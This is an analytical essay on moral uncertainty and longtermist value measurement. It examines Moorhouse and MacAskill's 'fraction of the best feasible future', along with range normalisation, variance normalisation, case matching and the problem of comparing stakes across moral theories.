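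The competitive ratio is useful for comparing rules. A skier who always rents could end up paying any multiple of the hindsight cost, so her rule is worse than one that limits the multiple, even if she gets lucky this winter. But the ratio measures only the worst case, while MacAskill's tenth is an average over many cases. Working out a rule's worst case also requires a complete list of what could happen. For the skier, that is a list of season lengths, but nobody has such a list for the future of humanity.

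### A baseline that doesn't move

Moorhouse and MacAskill choose a level of knowledge between Jill's and complete foresight. In a footnote, they say that the percentile that defines the best feasible future comes from a "pseudo-objective" probability distribution. The probabilities are those that an imaginary observer would assign if they were much better informed than we are, but not omniscient. The observer can't predict chaotic processes, in which tiny differences at the start lead to very different results. Following *AGI and Lock-in*, a report by Lukas Finnveden and colleagues on whether advanced AI could fix a society's values in place for a very long time, they don't assume that one distribution is objectively correct.

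The observer has to be ignorant of something. If everything that will happen is already settled, an omniscient observer would give the actual future a probability of one. That future would also be at the 99.99th percentile, so whatever happened would count as the best feasible future and no value could be lost.

An observer as ignorant as the reader would cause a different problem. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that if the reader's own probabilities at the time of reading defined the best feasible future, she could never change her mind about how valuable it is. Suppose she thinks its value is 50 and later learns that she badly underestimated what people can do. We would want to say she was wrong, but on this definition 50 was correct.

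The best feasible outcome depends heavily on how much the observer knows about people. If it is certain that Professor Procrastinate won't write the review, the best feasible outcome is 5, as on the actualist baseline. If it thinks there is one chance in a thousand that he will, the 99.99th percentile is 10, as on the possibilist baseline. The footnote mentions chaos but doesn't specify whether the observer can foresee laziness, cowardice or a change of heart.

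Moorhouse and MacAskill also keep the standard fixed when people act to improve the future. Otherwise, they say, it would move away "like a receding oasis" as the future got better. Suppose the average future is worth 5 and the future at the 99.99th percentile is worth 50, so we expect a tenth of the best feasible value. Then an action doubles the value of every outcome. If the standard doubled too, we would still expect a tenth of it, but because it stays at 50, we now expect a fifth.

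| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average future | 5 | 10 |
| 99.99th percentile | 50 | 100 |
| Fraction if the standard moves | 10% | 10% |
| Fraction if the standard stays at 50 | 10% | 20% |

If the standard moved, one of the most valuable things anyone could do would count as no gain, and halving the value of every outcome would count as no loss. Some harmful acts would even count as gains. Suppose that futures worth more than 25 are so rare that they hardly affect the average, and that someone makes them impossible, so that humanity gets a future worth 25 instead. The 99.99th percentile falls to 25 while the average stays at about 5, so the fraction rises from 10 to about 20 per cent.

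MacAskill and Trammell keep the unit point fixed when someone learns something new, and the same approach works when someone acts. For their purposes, this also settles the date from which to measure the best feasible future. If humanity makes a mistake after they set the standard, and the best feasible value falls from 100 to 40, the standard stays at 100. A future worth 20 is then worth a fifth of the standard, not half.

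However, the essays are inconsistent about whose probabilities to use. Before the footnote, Moorhouse and MacAskill describe the best feasible future as the 99.99th percentile of "our distribution". Forethought's supplement refers to "your probability distribution". These definitions can give very different answers. Suppose you think there is a 1 per cent chance that the laws of nature allow a future worth 100, and that if they do, humanity has a one in ten chance of reaching it. If they don't, the 99.99th percentile is 10. On your own probabilities, a future worth 100 has a one in a thousand chance, so it is the best feasible future, and a future worth 5 has 5 per cent of its value. If you knew that the laws ruled out a future worth 100, a future worth 5 would have 50 per cent of the best feasible value.

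The better-informed observer presumably knows the laws of nature. You think it is 99 per cent likely that the observer's standard is 10, in which case the future worth 5 has 50 per cent of the best feasible value. You think it is 1 per cent likely that the standard is 100, in which case that future has 5 per cent. Your expected fraction is 0.99 × 50 + 0.01 × 5, or just under 50 per cent. Your opinions about the future are the same, but the fraction is ten times higher because your doubts about physics no longer raise the standard.

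In practice, nobody can supply the observer's distribution. A panel of forecasters could report only its own probabilities, and averaging them wouldn't show what someone much better informed would think. We can guess, as in the physics example, what the observer might know and how each possibility would affect the standard. MacAskill's tenth is best understood as a guess of this kind. The observer knows more facts than we do but can't tell us which moral view is correct, because the footnote applies the distribution to one moral view at a time.

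We also can't check such a guess the way we check weather forecasts. If a forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of rain on a thousand days, we can count how many were wet. Humanity will have only one long-run future, and the standard depends on the best one in 10,000 of the futures it might have had. Two careful people could disagree about those futures by a factor of ten, and later events probably wouldn't show who was right.

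## How can moral theories that disagree be put on one scale?

Knowing more facts doesn't settle which moral view is correct, and the same future can be worth very different fractions of the best achievable future on different views. We can't simply average these fractions, because the gamble method doesn't make a unit of value the same size on every view.

### Numbers without a common unit

Economists met this problem when they tried to compare the strength of different people's preferences. Suppose Alice prefers coffee to tea and Bob prefers beer to vodka. We can use each person's choices between gambles to build a scale of how strongly they prefer some things to others. But we can't tell from the two scales alone whether Alice's preference is twice as strong as Bob's (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020, *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*).

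Moral theories are similarly hard to put on one scale. Average utilitarianism ranks populations by their average wellbeing, so it implies that halving average wellbeing to quadruple the population is wrong. Total utilitarianism adds up everyone's wellbeing, which would double in this case, so it implies that not making the change is wrong. Someone unsure which theory is correct can't use either one to work out which mistake would be worse.

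A simple way to put different people's preferences on one scale is the zero-one rule, which scores each person's worst option 0 and best option 1. Economists call the method of adding up these scores relative utilitarianism. Suppose Ann and Ben are choosing a restaurant. Ann's scores are 1 for Thai, 0.9 for Indian and 0 for Italian, and Ben's are 0.1, 0 and 1. Thai wins with a total of 1.1, ahead of Italian with 1 and Indian with 0.9.

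Amartya Sen objected in 1970 that other rules are just as even-handed. One of them gives the worst option 0 and makes each person's scores add up to 1. Ann's scores add up to 1.9 and Ben's to 1.1, so we divide each person's scores by their total. Italian now wins with about 0.91, against 0.62 for Thai. Both rules treat Ann and Ben alike, but they lead to different choices of restaurant.

Most methods for combining moral theories fit one formula. If pᵢ is a person's degree of belief in theory i, the combined value of a prospect X is

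V(X) = Σ pᵢ × (vᵢ(X) − vᵢ(extinction)) / sᵢ,

where sᵢ is the amount of value that serves as the unit for theory i. The methods differ in how they choose s. A collaborator of Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord explains in a blog post, *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, why a weighted sum is hard to avoid. Suppose we refuse to choose any option if another is better on some theory and worse on none. Ties aside, our choices will then maximise some weighted sum of the theories' values.

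### Three views and two options

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare methods using three utilitarian views, each with a probability of one third. On the first, value has no limit in either direction; on the second, both good and bad have limits; on the third, only good has a limit. The table gives each view's values on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1.

| | Unbounded | Bounded both ways | Bounded above only |
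|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The simplest method averages these columns as they stand, so s is the distance from extinction to the best feasible future:

sᵢ = vᵢ(best) − vᵢ(extinction).

Common-sense utopia then has a combined value of (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.53. The argument for this method is convenience, since each view's fraction is already measured against the gap between extinction and the best feasible future. But averaging the fractions assumes that this gap matters equally on all three views. Moorhouse and MacAskill call that assumption "entirely arbitrary".

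They then compare two options. Here, eutopia means the best feasible future and dystopia the worst. The safe option has a 90 per cent chance of common-sense utopia, a 5 per cent chance of eutopia and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. The ambitious option has a 70 per cent chance of eutopia, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of dystopia.

| | Unbounded | Bounded both ways | Bounded above only | Average |
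|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Ambitious option | 0.6 | 0.6 | −999.3 | −333 |

The ambitious option looks far worse than extinction, entirely because of the view in the third column, on which a 10 per cent chance of dystopia subtracts 1,000 from the option's value. The ambitious option would come out ahead only if the chance of dystopia fell from 10 per cent to about 0.005 per cent and the chance of extinction rose by the same amount. Two thirds of this person's belief is in views on which dystopia is only as bad as eutopia is good, but those views hardly affect the result.

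### From the worst future to the best

In 2000, the philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed a moral version of the zero-one rule, which he called the principle of equity among moral theories. In any choice, it treats each theory's best available option as equally good and each theory's worst as equally bad. The rule is meant to be fair, since it prevents a theory from dominating simply because its numbers are bigger.

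The main problem with rescaling theories separately for each choice is that adding an option nobody would choose can change which of the others wins. Suppose someone has 60 per cent belief in a theory on which option A is worth 1 and option B is worth 0, and 40 per cent belief in another on which A is worth 0 and B is worth 1. A wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Adding a terrible option C, worth −9 on the first theory and 0 on the second, widens the first theory's range to 10, so rescaling shrinks its gap between A and B from 1 to 0.1. B then wins by 0.94 to 0.6.

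Sepielli makes this objection in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories* (2013) and adds that the principle can lead people to choose a course of action when a better one is available. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prove that any method that rescales theories for each choice can recommend A over B, B over C, and C over A. They prefer to fix the scale once, across all the choices someone might face.

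Applied to futures, this gives a single range from the worst feasible future to the best:

sᵢ = vᵢ(best) − vᵢ(worst).

The range is 2 on the unbounded view, 2 on the view with limits on both good and bad, and 10,001 on the view with a limit only on good. After dividing each view's values by its range, we get an average gain over extinction of (0.025 + 0.385 + 0.0001)/3, or about 0.14, for the safe option and (0.3 + 0.3 − 0.1)/3, or about 0.17, for the ambitious one. The ranking flips, and the ambitious option now comes first. On the last view, dystopia is still 10,000 times as bad as eutopia is good, but dividing by 10,001 has cut the penalty for a 10 per cent chance of dystopia from 1,000 to 0.1.

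A theory's range depends only on its two extremes, so scaling by range can give a theory far too much influence. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord imagine Sophie, who is 99 per cent confident in a utilitarian view on which value runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1 per cent confident in a view on which lying is absolutely wrong. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying.

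Suppose her family has four members and a life of agony is as bad as a happy life is good. On the utilitarian view, saving them is worth one five-billionth of the range. On the absolutist view, lying loses the whole range. After we weight each view by how likely she thinks it is, the case against lying is about 50 million times stronger than the case for it. It would still be stronger if she gave the absolutist view a chance of only one in 100 million.

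Range scaling also doesn't work if a theory has no best or worst outcome. Tarsney makes this point in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* about Sepielli's suggestion of using the best and worst conceivable options. For futures, physical limits on what humanity can achieve solve this problem, but they also make the scale depend on physics.

### Giving theories equal spread

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord argue for measuring how widely a theory's values spread, instead of how far the extremes lie apart. Their unit is the standard deviation:

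sᵢ = σᵢ = √(average of (vᵢ(X) − mᵢ)²),

where mᵢ is the theory's average value and the averages run over all the outcomes or options, weighted by their probabilities. They call the method variance normalisation, since the variance is the square of the standard deviation.

It gives a better answer in Sophie's case. If the absolutist view forbids half of all options, its standard deviation is half its range, so lying is two standard deviations worse than not lying. If options on the utilitarian view typically differ from the average by about 100 lives, saving four people is worth 0.04 standard deviations. After weighting by her beliefs, that is about 0.04 in favour of lying and 0.02 against, so Sophie should lie.

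The main argument is that people who believe equally in two theories should let them influence their choices equally, a principle called "equal say". Suppose two options have values of −4 and 1 on one theory, and 3 and 4 on another. If we plot each theory as a point with these values as its coordinates, every theory on which the options are equally good lies on a diagonal line. Such a theory can't affect the choice, so we can measure a theory's influence by its distance from the line. The distances here are about 3.5 and 0.7, so the first theory has five times as much influence. Multiplying the second theory's values by five gives both equal say.

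Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord say that this distance equals the standard deviation. Strictly, it is the standard deviation times the square root of the number of options, but that number is the same for every theory, so the argument still holds. The argument assumes straight-line distance. If distance is instead the largest difference on any single option, the same argument supports range scaling. If it is the sum of the differences, the argument supports scaling by the average distance from the median.

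They also have an argument from voting. Suppose we don't know how a person's beliefs will be divided among theories, and we slightly raise her belief in one of them. On average, her choices then improve by that theory's standards. Variance normalisation is the only method that makes this improvement equal for every theory. If we count only how often her choice changes, and not how much it improves, the argument favours a different measure of spread. Their collaborator is less optimistic, and writes that the joint work on finding a principled method failed "in a certain sense".

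Giving theories equal say is disputable. It's unclear how a theory, unlike a person, could be treated unfairly, and if more is at stake on one theory than on another, perhaps we should accept that. The authors disagree with each other about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare. They suggest that it can still serve as a compromise for someone who doesn't want one theory to decide everything, or who thinks the theories have no true common scale.

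How to weight outcomes is harder to settle. *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), a book by MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Ord, discusses the objection that the result depends on how we count options, such as whether pushing a switch left and pushing it right are one option or two. Assigning a probability to each region of possibilities can solve this, since splitting an option also splits its probability. For these probabilities, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord propose using a person's fundamental prior, the probabilities she would have before any evidence.

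Using their own assumptions about the spread of outcomes, Moorhouse and MacAskill report that variance normalisation makes the two options about equally attractive for the three views, with the safe one slightly ahead. The table shows how much such assumptions matter. It uses a prior that gives the best feasible future a 1 per cent chance and divides almost all the rest equally between common-sense utopia and extinction, and it varies the small remaining chance of the worst feasible future. The figures are gains over extinction in standard deviations, averaged over the three views.

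| Prior chance of the worst future | Safe option | Ambitious option |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.72 | 1.55 |
| 0.1% | 0.79 | 1.35 |
| 0.03% | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 0.01% | 0.81 | −0.83 |

The two options come out equal if the worst future has about a 0.04 per cent chance. On the view where dystopia is extremely bad, almost all the spread comes from dystopia, so lowering its chance shrinks the standard deviation and gives that view more weight. The chance of dystopia in the ambitious option stays at 10 per cent in every row. I doubt anyone can tell, before seeing any evidence, whether a worst feasible future has a 0.1 or a 0.01 per cent chance, yet the choice between the options depends on it.

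### Matching cases

We can also look for particular cases in which a difference in value seems to be the same size on two theories. If the difference between outcomes Y and Z is the same on theories i and j, then

sᵢ / sⱼ = (vᵢ(Y) − vᵢ(Z)) / (vⱼ(Y) − vⱼ(Z)).

One way to put two theories on a common scale is to find options whose values are spaced in the same proportions on both, and treat the differences between those options as equal. Sepielli proposed this in 2009, but MacAskill showed that different sets of options can imply different scales. Suppose six options are worth 0, 1, 2, 10, 12 and 14 on one theory and 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12 on another. The first three are 1 apart on both theories, so the two theories' units seem to be equal. The last three are 2 apart on the first theory and 1 apart on the second, so one unit on the second now seems to equal two on the first. Sepielli later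 dropped the proposal.

Tarsney proposes matching theories by their content. He imagines Clara, who is sure that pleasure is good but unsure whether beauty is also good in itself. Her two theories agree about why pleasure matters and how much, so a unit of pleasure can be the common unit. Suppose she thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that beauty counts too. A concert offers 10 units of pleasure and beauty that would be worth 20 units if beauty counts, so its expected value is 10 + 0.25 × 20 = 15. A party offers 13 units of pleasure and no beauty, so she should go to the concert.

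Clara can use this method because the two theories agree about pleasure in every respect. Tarsney accepts that theories may not always agree in this way. Someone might think that pleasure alone has value if there are objective moral facts, and that beauty also has value only if morality depends on what people happen to value. In that case, a unit of pleasure may have different values on the two theories.

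Moorhouse and MacAskill link their three views in two steps. First, they treat bads as equally bad on the unbounded view and the view with a limit only on good, because on both views each additional bad is as bad as the last. They support this by imagining the limit on good getting lower until nothing good counts. Only suffering would then matter, and it seems plausible that suffering is as bad on that view as on ordinary utilitarianism. Second, their two bounded views place the limit on good at the same point, so the value of reaching that limit can also be equal on both.

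If the best feasible future is worth 1 on the unbounded view, the worst is worth −1 on that view and on the view with a limit only on good. The best future is worth only 0.0001 on the two bounded views. The safe option has a combined value of about 0.017 and the ambitious one about 0.167, ten times as much. This agrees with Moorhouse and MacAskill's result that pairwise matching makes the ambitious option look far more attractive.

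The methods also give different answers for how much of the best feasible value common-sense utopia achieves. Each row of the table uses its own units, so values can be compared only within a row.

| What the views have in common | Safe option | Ambitious option | Common-sense utopia's share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction to best | 0.53 | −333 | 53% |
| Worst to extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 | 40% |
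| Worst to best | 0.14 | 0.17 | 40% |
| Standard deviation (worst future at 0.03%) | 0.80 | 0.55 | 16% |
| Matched cases | 0.017 | 0.167 | 0.03% |

Matching can also let one theory determine almost every choice, depending on where we match. Suppose we scale average and total utilitarianism so that they agree about worlds with one person. In a world of eight billion people with a wellbeing of 10 each, halving wellbeing and quadrupling the population adds 80 billion on the total view and subtracts 5 on the average view. The total view then determines the choice unless our credence in the average view is at least 16 billion times our credence in the total view. If we instead match the two theories at worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average view determines almost every real choice.

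Matching by content has a similar problem. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord describe a view on which saving lives matters just as it does on utilitarianism, but lying is wrong unless it does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If we match the two theories by the value of a life, which is the natural way to do it, then someone who gives that view a one-in-a-million chance of being true should refuse to lie even to save billions of people.

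### A universal scale

Some philosophers think moral theories don't need matching because they already share a scale. On this account, value has an absolute size, and a theory includes a claim about that size as well as a ranking. We could then set every scaling factor s to 1 and average the values directly.

Some changes of mind seem to be about how much things matter, and not only about how options rank. A person who used to care only about humans might come to think that animals' suffering matters just as much as ours. She would naturally say that she had underestimated the importance of animals, not that human suffering had become half as important because it now shared its importance with animal suffering. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord call two theories "amplifications" of one another if they rank options the same way but differ in how much they take to be at stake. If two theories can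 differ in this way, the difference must lie in something beyond their rankings.

The main objection is that if two theories make the same recommendations for the same reasons, nothing seems left to explain why everything matters twice as much according to one of them. A value function can't explain this either, because its unit is arbitrary.

Even if a universal scale exists, we would still have to find out where each theory lies on it. Suppose the two bounded views in the three-view example share a unit. The ambitious option is then better if the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is more than about 1,800 times as large on the unbounded view as on the bounded ones. Pairwise matching sets this ratio at 10,000, and averaging the original columns sets it at 1. A defender of a universal scale would have to say whether the true ratio is above or below 1,800.

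Jacob Ross suggested in 2006 working backwards from judgements about what an uncertain person should do. Someone who feels sure that the safe option is the sensible choice could conclude that the figure is below 1,800. Tarsney objects that this doesn't explain the comparison. It also doesn't help anyone who wanted the scale in order to decide between the options.

### What happens when the universe grows

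Moorhouse and MacAskill object to fixing the scale with a best or worst feasible future mainly because the value of those futures depends on the size of the affectable universe. In the 1920s, people discovered that it was far larger than they had thought, which made the best feasible future over a billion times better on an unbounded view. Anyone who had set that future at 1 would have had to divide the value of everything else on that view by the same factor.

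Suppose someone splits her belief equally between an unbounded view and a bounded one. On the bounded view, T ideal star systems are worth T/(T + ¼). A steady plan is certain to fill one star system with happy people. A bold plan has a 50% chance of filling ten and a 50% chance of ending in extinction. The table shows each plan's value for two sizes of the reachable universe, with extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1.

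| | Ten stars in reach | Ten billion stars in reach |
|---|---|---|
| Steady plan, unbounded view | 0.1 | 0.0000000001 |
| Bold plan, unbounded view | 0.5 | 0.0000000005 |
| Steady plan, bounded view | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Bold plan, bounded view | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Steady plan, average | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Bold plan, average | 0.50 | 0.24 |

She should choose the bold plan before the discovery and the steady plan afterwards, although neither plan would affect the newly discovered stars. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this switch absurd, and they seem right. Scales that run from the worst future to the best, or from the worst to extinction, have the same problem.

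It also exposes her to a money pump, since she would pay a small fee to swap the steady plan for the bold one before the discovery and another to swap back afterwards. Both views rank this below keeping the steady plan throughout. *Accounting for Context* (2026) proves the related result that some ways of combining moral theories violate the weak Pareto principle if degrees of belief in the theories can shift with the context. On this principle, an action that is worse than another on every theory must be worse overall.

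Variance normalisation avoids the swap if the probabilities behind it never change, which is one reason Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord use a fundamental prior. The discovery changes her beliefs but not the prior, so each view keeps its unit. They add that using current beliefs instead would lead people to make choices they know they will later regret.

However, her prior has to include the possibility of a large universe, or she could never have learned about it. Suppose it gives a 99 per cent chance to ten stars and 1 per cent to ten billion, and that in either case half of all futures fill every star and half achieve nothing. On the unbounded view, the standard deviation is about 700 million star systems, nearly all of it due to the 1 per cent chance of a large universe. The bold plan is ahead on that view by four star systems, or about six billionths of a standard deviation. On the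 bounded view, the steady plan is ahead by 0.64 standard deviations. She should therefore choose the steady plan both before and after the discovery.

So the fixed prior stops the unbounded view from losing weight when the news arrives, but only because the view had almost no weight in such choices to begin with. It wouldn't regain any if the universe turned out to have only ten stars. If current beliefs replaced the prior, the news would cut the view's weight by a factor of about seven instead of a billion, but learning for certain that there were only ten stars would multiply it by about 140 million.

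Moorhouse and MacAskill raise a version of this problem in a footnote. Someone with an unbounded view who didn't know what the world was like would want the most influence in worlds where people can create enormous, perhaps infinite, value. She would give up influence in worlds like ours to get it, so the unbounded view should have very little effect on what we do here. This weakens their suggestion that variance normalisation favours unbounded views. In their example, it favours them if the best feasible future is rare, but they calculate the variance only over futures that are feasible in our universe.

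The variance may even be infinite. If the prior includes an endless list of futures worth 2, 4, 8 and so on, each a third as likely as the one before, the average value is finite but the variance is infinite, because the squared values grow faster than their probabilities shrink. Dividing by an infinite standard deviation gives every future a value of zero on the unbounded view. *Moral Uncertainty* says variance has an advantage over range because it applies to many unbounded theories, but this is true only where the prior keeps the variance finite.

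Matching cases avoids the objection because it can use cases whose size doesn't depend on astronomy. In this example, a tiny amount of good T is worth about 4T on the bounded view. If it is worth the same on the unbounded view, one ideal star system is worth 4 on that view. The steady plan is then worth 4 on the unbounded view and 0.8 on the bounded view, while the bold plan is worth 20 and 0.49 respectively. The bold plan comes out ahead before and after the discovery.

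On this scale, though, filling ten billion star systems is worth 40 billion on the unbounded view and at most 1 on the bounded view. Someone almost certain of the bounded view would have to give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 50% chance of filling all those systems and a 50% chance of extinction, unless she gave the unbounded view a probability below about one in 70 billion.

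## Does "fraction of value" still mean anything under moral uncertainty?

Moorhouse and MacAskill define the best feasible future relative to one moral view at a time. Someone who divides her belief among several views therefore has several best futures. If she says that a future has a tenth of the best possible value, we have to ask which of those best futures she is comparing it to.

Those futures could be very different even if the views agree about nearly everything today. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* compares two theories of wellbeing, one on which only the quality of people's experiences matters and another on which people are better off when they get what they want. Both favour curing diseases and ending extreme poverty, because health and money help with either goal. But a civilisation with advanced technology could design lives for one goal alone, and people whose lives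 were designed for pleasure might feel a uniform bliss and want almost nothing. Eventually, pursuing a near-best future on one theory may rule out near-best futures on the other. The theories may therefore disagree most about the top of the scale, where the unit point lies.

### Three answers for one future

Suppose someone gives equal credence to two moral theories, A and B. The table shows what fraction of the best feasible value each of four futures achieves under each theory, with extinction set at 0.

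| Future | On theory A | On theory B |
|---|---|---|
| A's favourite | 1 | 0 |
| B's favourite | 0 | 1 |
| Compromise | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| X | 0.9 | 0.1 |

X's two fractions average 50 per cent. If she were about to learn which theory is correct, she should expect X to turn out to have that share of the best value. But this average doesn't compare X with any future that humanity could reach, because no future scores 100 per cent on both theories. The highest average is the compromise's 80 per cent, and X has 50/80 of that, or 62.5 per cent.

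Both figures assume that A and B have equal stakes, where a theory's stakes are the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future on that theory. If B's stakes are a hundred times A's, then X is worth 0.9 + 100 × 0.1 = 10.9 and the future B ranks highest is worth 100, so X has about 11 per cent of the best future's value.

| A's stakes compared with B's | Best future | X's share of it | The compromise's share of it |
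|---|---|---|---|
| A hundredth | B's favourite | 11% | 81% |
| Equal | Compromise | 62.5% | 100% |
| Four times | Compromise and A's favourite tie | 92.5% | 100% |
| A hundred times | A's favourite | 90% | 81% |

X's share in the third row is higher than its share on either theory. This can happen because the best future overall has less than the maximum achievable value on at least one theory, so X is compared with a lower baseline.

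X is not the best future in any row, because an even gamble between the compromise and A's favourite is worth 0.9 on A and 0.4 on B, which is as good as X on A and better on B. But X can lose anywhere from 7.5 per cent to nearly 90 per cent of the best value, depending on the stakes.

Belief and stakes also affect the result in the same way. Someone who thinks the stakes are equal but is 99 per cent sure of B gets the same 11 per cent for X. She can defend her 99 per cent with arguments for B, but it is unclear what could count as evidence about the stakes.

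### Is there a fact about the stakes?

Several philosophers think differences in value are never comparable across moral theories. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord attribute this view to James Hudson, Edward Gracely, and Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, and say Brian Hedden may agree. Broome thinks such differences are almost never comparable. If these philosophers are right, no row of the table is the correct one, and X has no particular share of the best value overall.

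The most general argument is that a theory's ranking of gambles leaves its unit of value arbitrary. If a theory is only its ranking, it makes no sense to say that the stakes are a hundred times higher under theory B than under theory A.

Other arguments rely on particular pairs of theories. Prioritarianism gives extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off, say twice the weight of the same benefit to a rich person. It could agree with utilitarianism about the value of helping the rich and double the value of helping the poor, or agree about the poor and halve the value of helping the rich. Both readings rank options the same way, but prioritarianism's stakes are twice as large on the first, and nothing in either theory determines which reading is right.

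Hedden considers how to compare value across average and total utilitarianism. The most natural comparison lets the total view decide choices about large populations, even for someone almost certain of the average view. He calls this "crazy" and argues that every way of comparing the two lets one swamp the other in some range of cases. Greaves and Ord are inclined to accept the swamping. Hedden's example shows that people may be unable to accept the comparison that looks most natural, but it can't show that the comparison is false, since that much more might really be at stake if the total view is true.

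MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that a few hard cases prove only that some comparisons fail, while others seem easy. For example, if Peter Singer is right about our duties to the poor, our obligation to give to charity is much stronger than if he is wrong. We also understand someone who says she used to think stealing from big corporations was mildly wrong and now thinks it is outrageous. If the argument about units were sound, all such remarks would be meaningless.

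A sceptic can answer that these remarks only describe how she ranks wrongs. Perhaps the woman has only moved stealing down her list, from slightly worse than jaywalking to worse than lying. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord object that rank can't explain why someone who thinks animals probably have no rights may still be wise not to order the chicken. The wrong of eating it if animals do have rights seems much bigger than the loss of skipping it if they don't.

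However, *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) describes a kind of stakes that needs no common scale between theories. A choice is high-stakes for a theory if it matters far more than a typical choice by that theory's own standards. Choosing whether to eat meat at dinner is unusually serious if eating meat is on a par with cannibalism, but trivial on the rival view. A sceptic can accept this difference in stakes and still deny that the two theories share a unit.

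### What could fix the stakes?

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord answer the argument about units by saying that a theory includes reasons as well as a ranking. Suppose a woman thinks her family's welfare matters ten times as much as that of strangers, and later decides that everyone's matters equally. She might have concluded that family ties add no value, so her relatives count only as much as strangers did. Or she might have concluded that everyone is family, so strangers count as much as her relatives did.

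She would rank every option the same way whether she came to believe that family ties add nothing or that everyone is family. But on the second view, killing a stranger is wrong in two ways, because it destroys welfare and violates a relationship. It might be fitting for her to feel disappointed after the first change and to feel a new connection with strangers after the second.

If she adopts the version of theory B on which family ties add nothing, and its stakes equal A's, X has 62.5 per cent of the best value. If she adopts the other version, B's stakes are ten times larger and X has 19 per cent. B's ranking and her confidence in it are the same in both cases.

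The example is convincing because she can measure both versions against the view she used to hold. Someone who has always been impartial has no earlier view to compare the two versions with. Two reasons against killing on one theory may also add up to no more than one reason does on another. The difference in reasons explains how the stakes could differ, but doesn't show that they differ by a factor of ten.

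Attitudes may not supply the comparison either. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord name Ross and Sepielli among philosophers who look beyond a theory's structure for it, and suggest that we could compare the feelings that are fitting on each theory. But we would then need a common scale for the strength of feelings, and economists have the same problem with Alice's coffee and Bob's beer.

Tarsney has proposed using a third theory to compare two others. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord illustrate this with Abel, who isn't sure whether only pleasure matters, only accomplishment matters, or both do, but is sure how to weigh them if both do.

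| Future | Only pleasure matters | Only accomplishment matters | Both matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much pleasure | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Much accomplishment | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Some of each | 50 | 100 | 150 |

Abel assumes that a unit of pleasure is worth the same under both theories that value it, and likewise for accomplishment. If he believes equally in all three theories, the futures average about 67, 133 and 100, so the mixed future has 75 per cent of the value of the best one. His scale comes from a view about how the two goods compare, so he doesn't have to invent one.

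Beth has the same doubts as Abel, but she is certain that if pleasure and accomplishment both matter, neither can be weighed against the other. She therefore has no bridge, and it seems reasonable for her to say that the mixed future has no well-defined share of the best value overall. Abel would also have a problem if he had some belief in a fourth theory, on which accomplishment counts half as much as pleasure instead of twice as much, because his two bridges would then imply exchange rates that differ by a factor of four.

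Ross's proposal, to work backwards from what an uncertain person should do, applies to more theories, and Stefan Riedener gave it a formal basis. If a person's ranking under moral uncertainty satisfies axioms like those of von Neumann and Morgenstern, and never contradicts a comparison on which all her theories agree, then it maximises expected value on some common scale. We can then infer her theories' relative stakes from her choices. In the example with X, someone who finds the compromise exactly as good as A's favourite treats A's stakes as four times B's, so for her X has 92.5 per cent of the value of the best future.

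This gives her a well-defined fraction, but someone else with the same beliefs about A and B could rank the compromise differently and get another number. We could say that one of them is mistaken only if we knew which ranking an uncertain person ought to have. Under Riedener's approach, people would therefore dispute the ranking rather than the size of the stakes, and they may have firmer judgements about the ranking.

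The replies make it hard to believe that theories are never comparable. They are strongest for theories that share some of their content, such as versions of utilitarianism that disagree only about animals. They are much weaker for the two theories of wellbeing in Forethought's example, which favour health for different reasons and so don't clearly share a unit of value.

### Reporting one number per theory

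If theories A and B have no common scale, we can say that X has 90 per cent of the best feasible value on A and 10 per cent on B. Both numbers can still be interpreted in terms of gambles, and neither depends on the other theory's stakes.

The drawback is that we can't always say which future is better overall. For example, future X is better than the compromise under theory A but worse under theory B. The fraction is also undefined under some theories. If nothing matters, the best feasible future is exactly as good as extinction, so calculating the fraction means dividing zero by zero.

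Gracely, and later Gustafsson and Torpman, defended following the theory one finds most likely, which produces a single number. Under this rule, someone who is 51 per cent sure of theory A would say that X has 90 per cent of the best value, but if her confidence in A fell to 49 per cent, she would say 10 per cent.

The number also depends on how we divide up theories. Suppose she has 60 per cent belief in A and 40 per cent in B, then notices that A has two versions, each with 30 per cent. B is now the likeliest theory, and X falls from 90 to 10 per cent although she hasn't changed her mind about anything. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt add that the rule ignores stakes, so she would act on a 51 per cent belief that one option is slightly better even if she had a 49 per cent belief that it is enormously worse. This approach still gives a fraction of value, but only according to her favourite theory.

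### Letting the theories vote

Bostrom and others have suggested treating moral uncertainty like a debate in a parliament, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024) recount. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely the person deciding thinks it is, and the delegates can make deals. If A and B have equal numbers of delegates, neither side can count on getting its favourite. If they tossed a coin, each would expect 0.5 by its own standard, so both would gain by agreeing on the compromise at 0.8.

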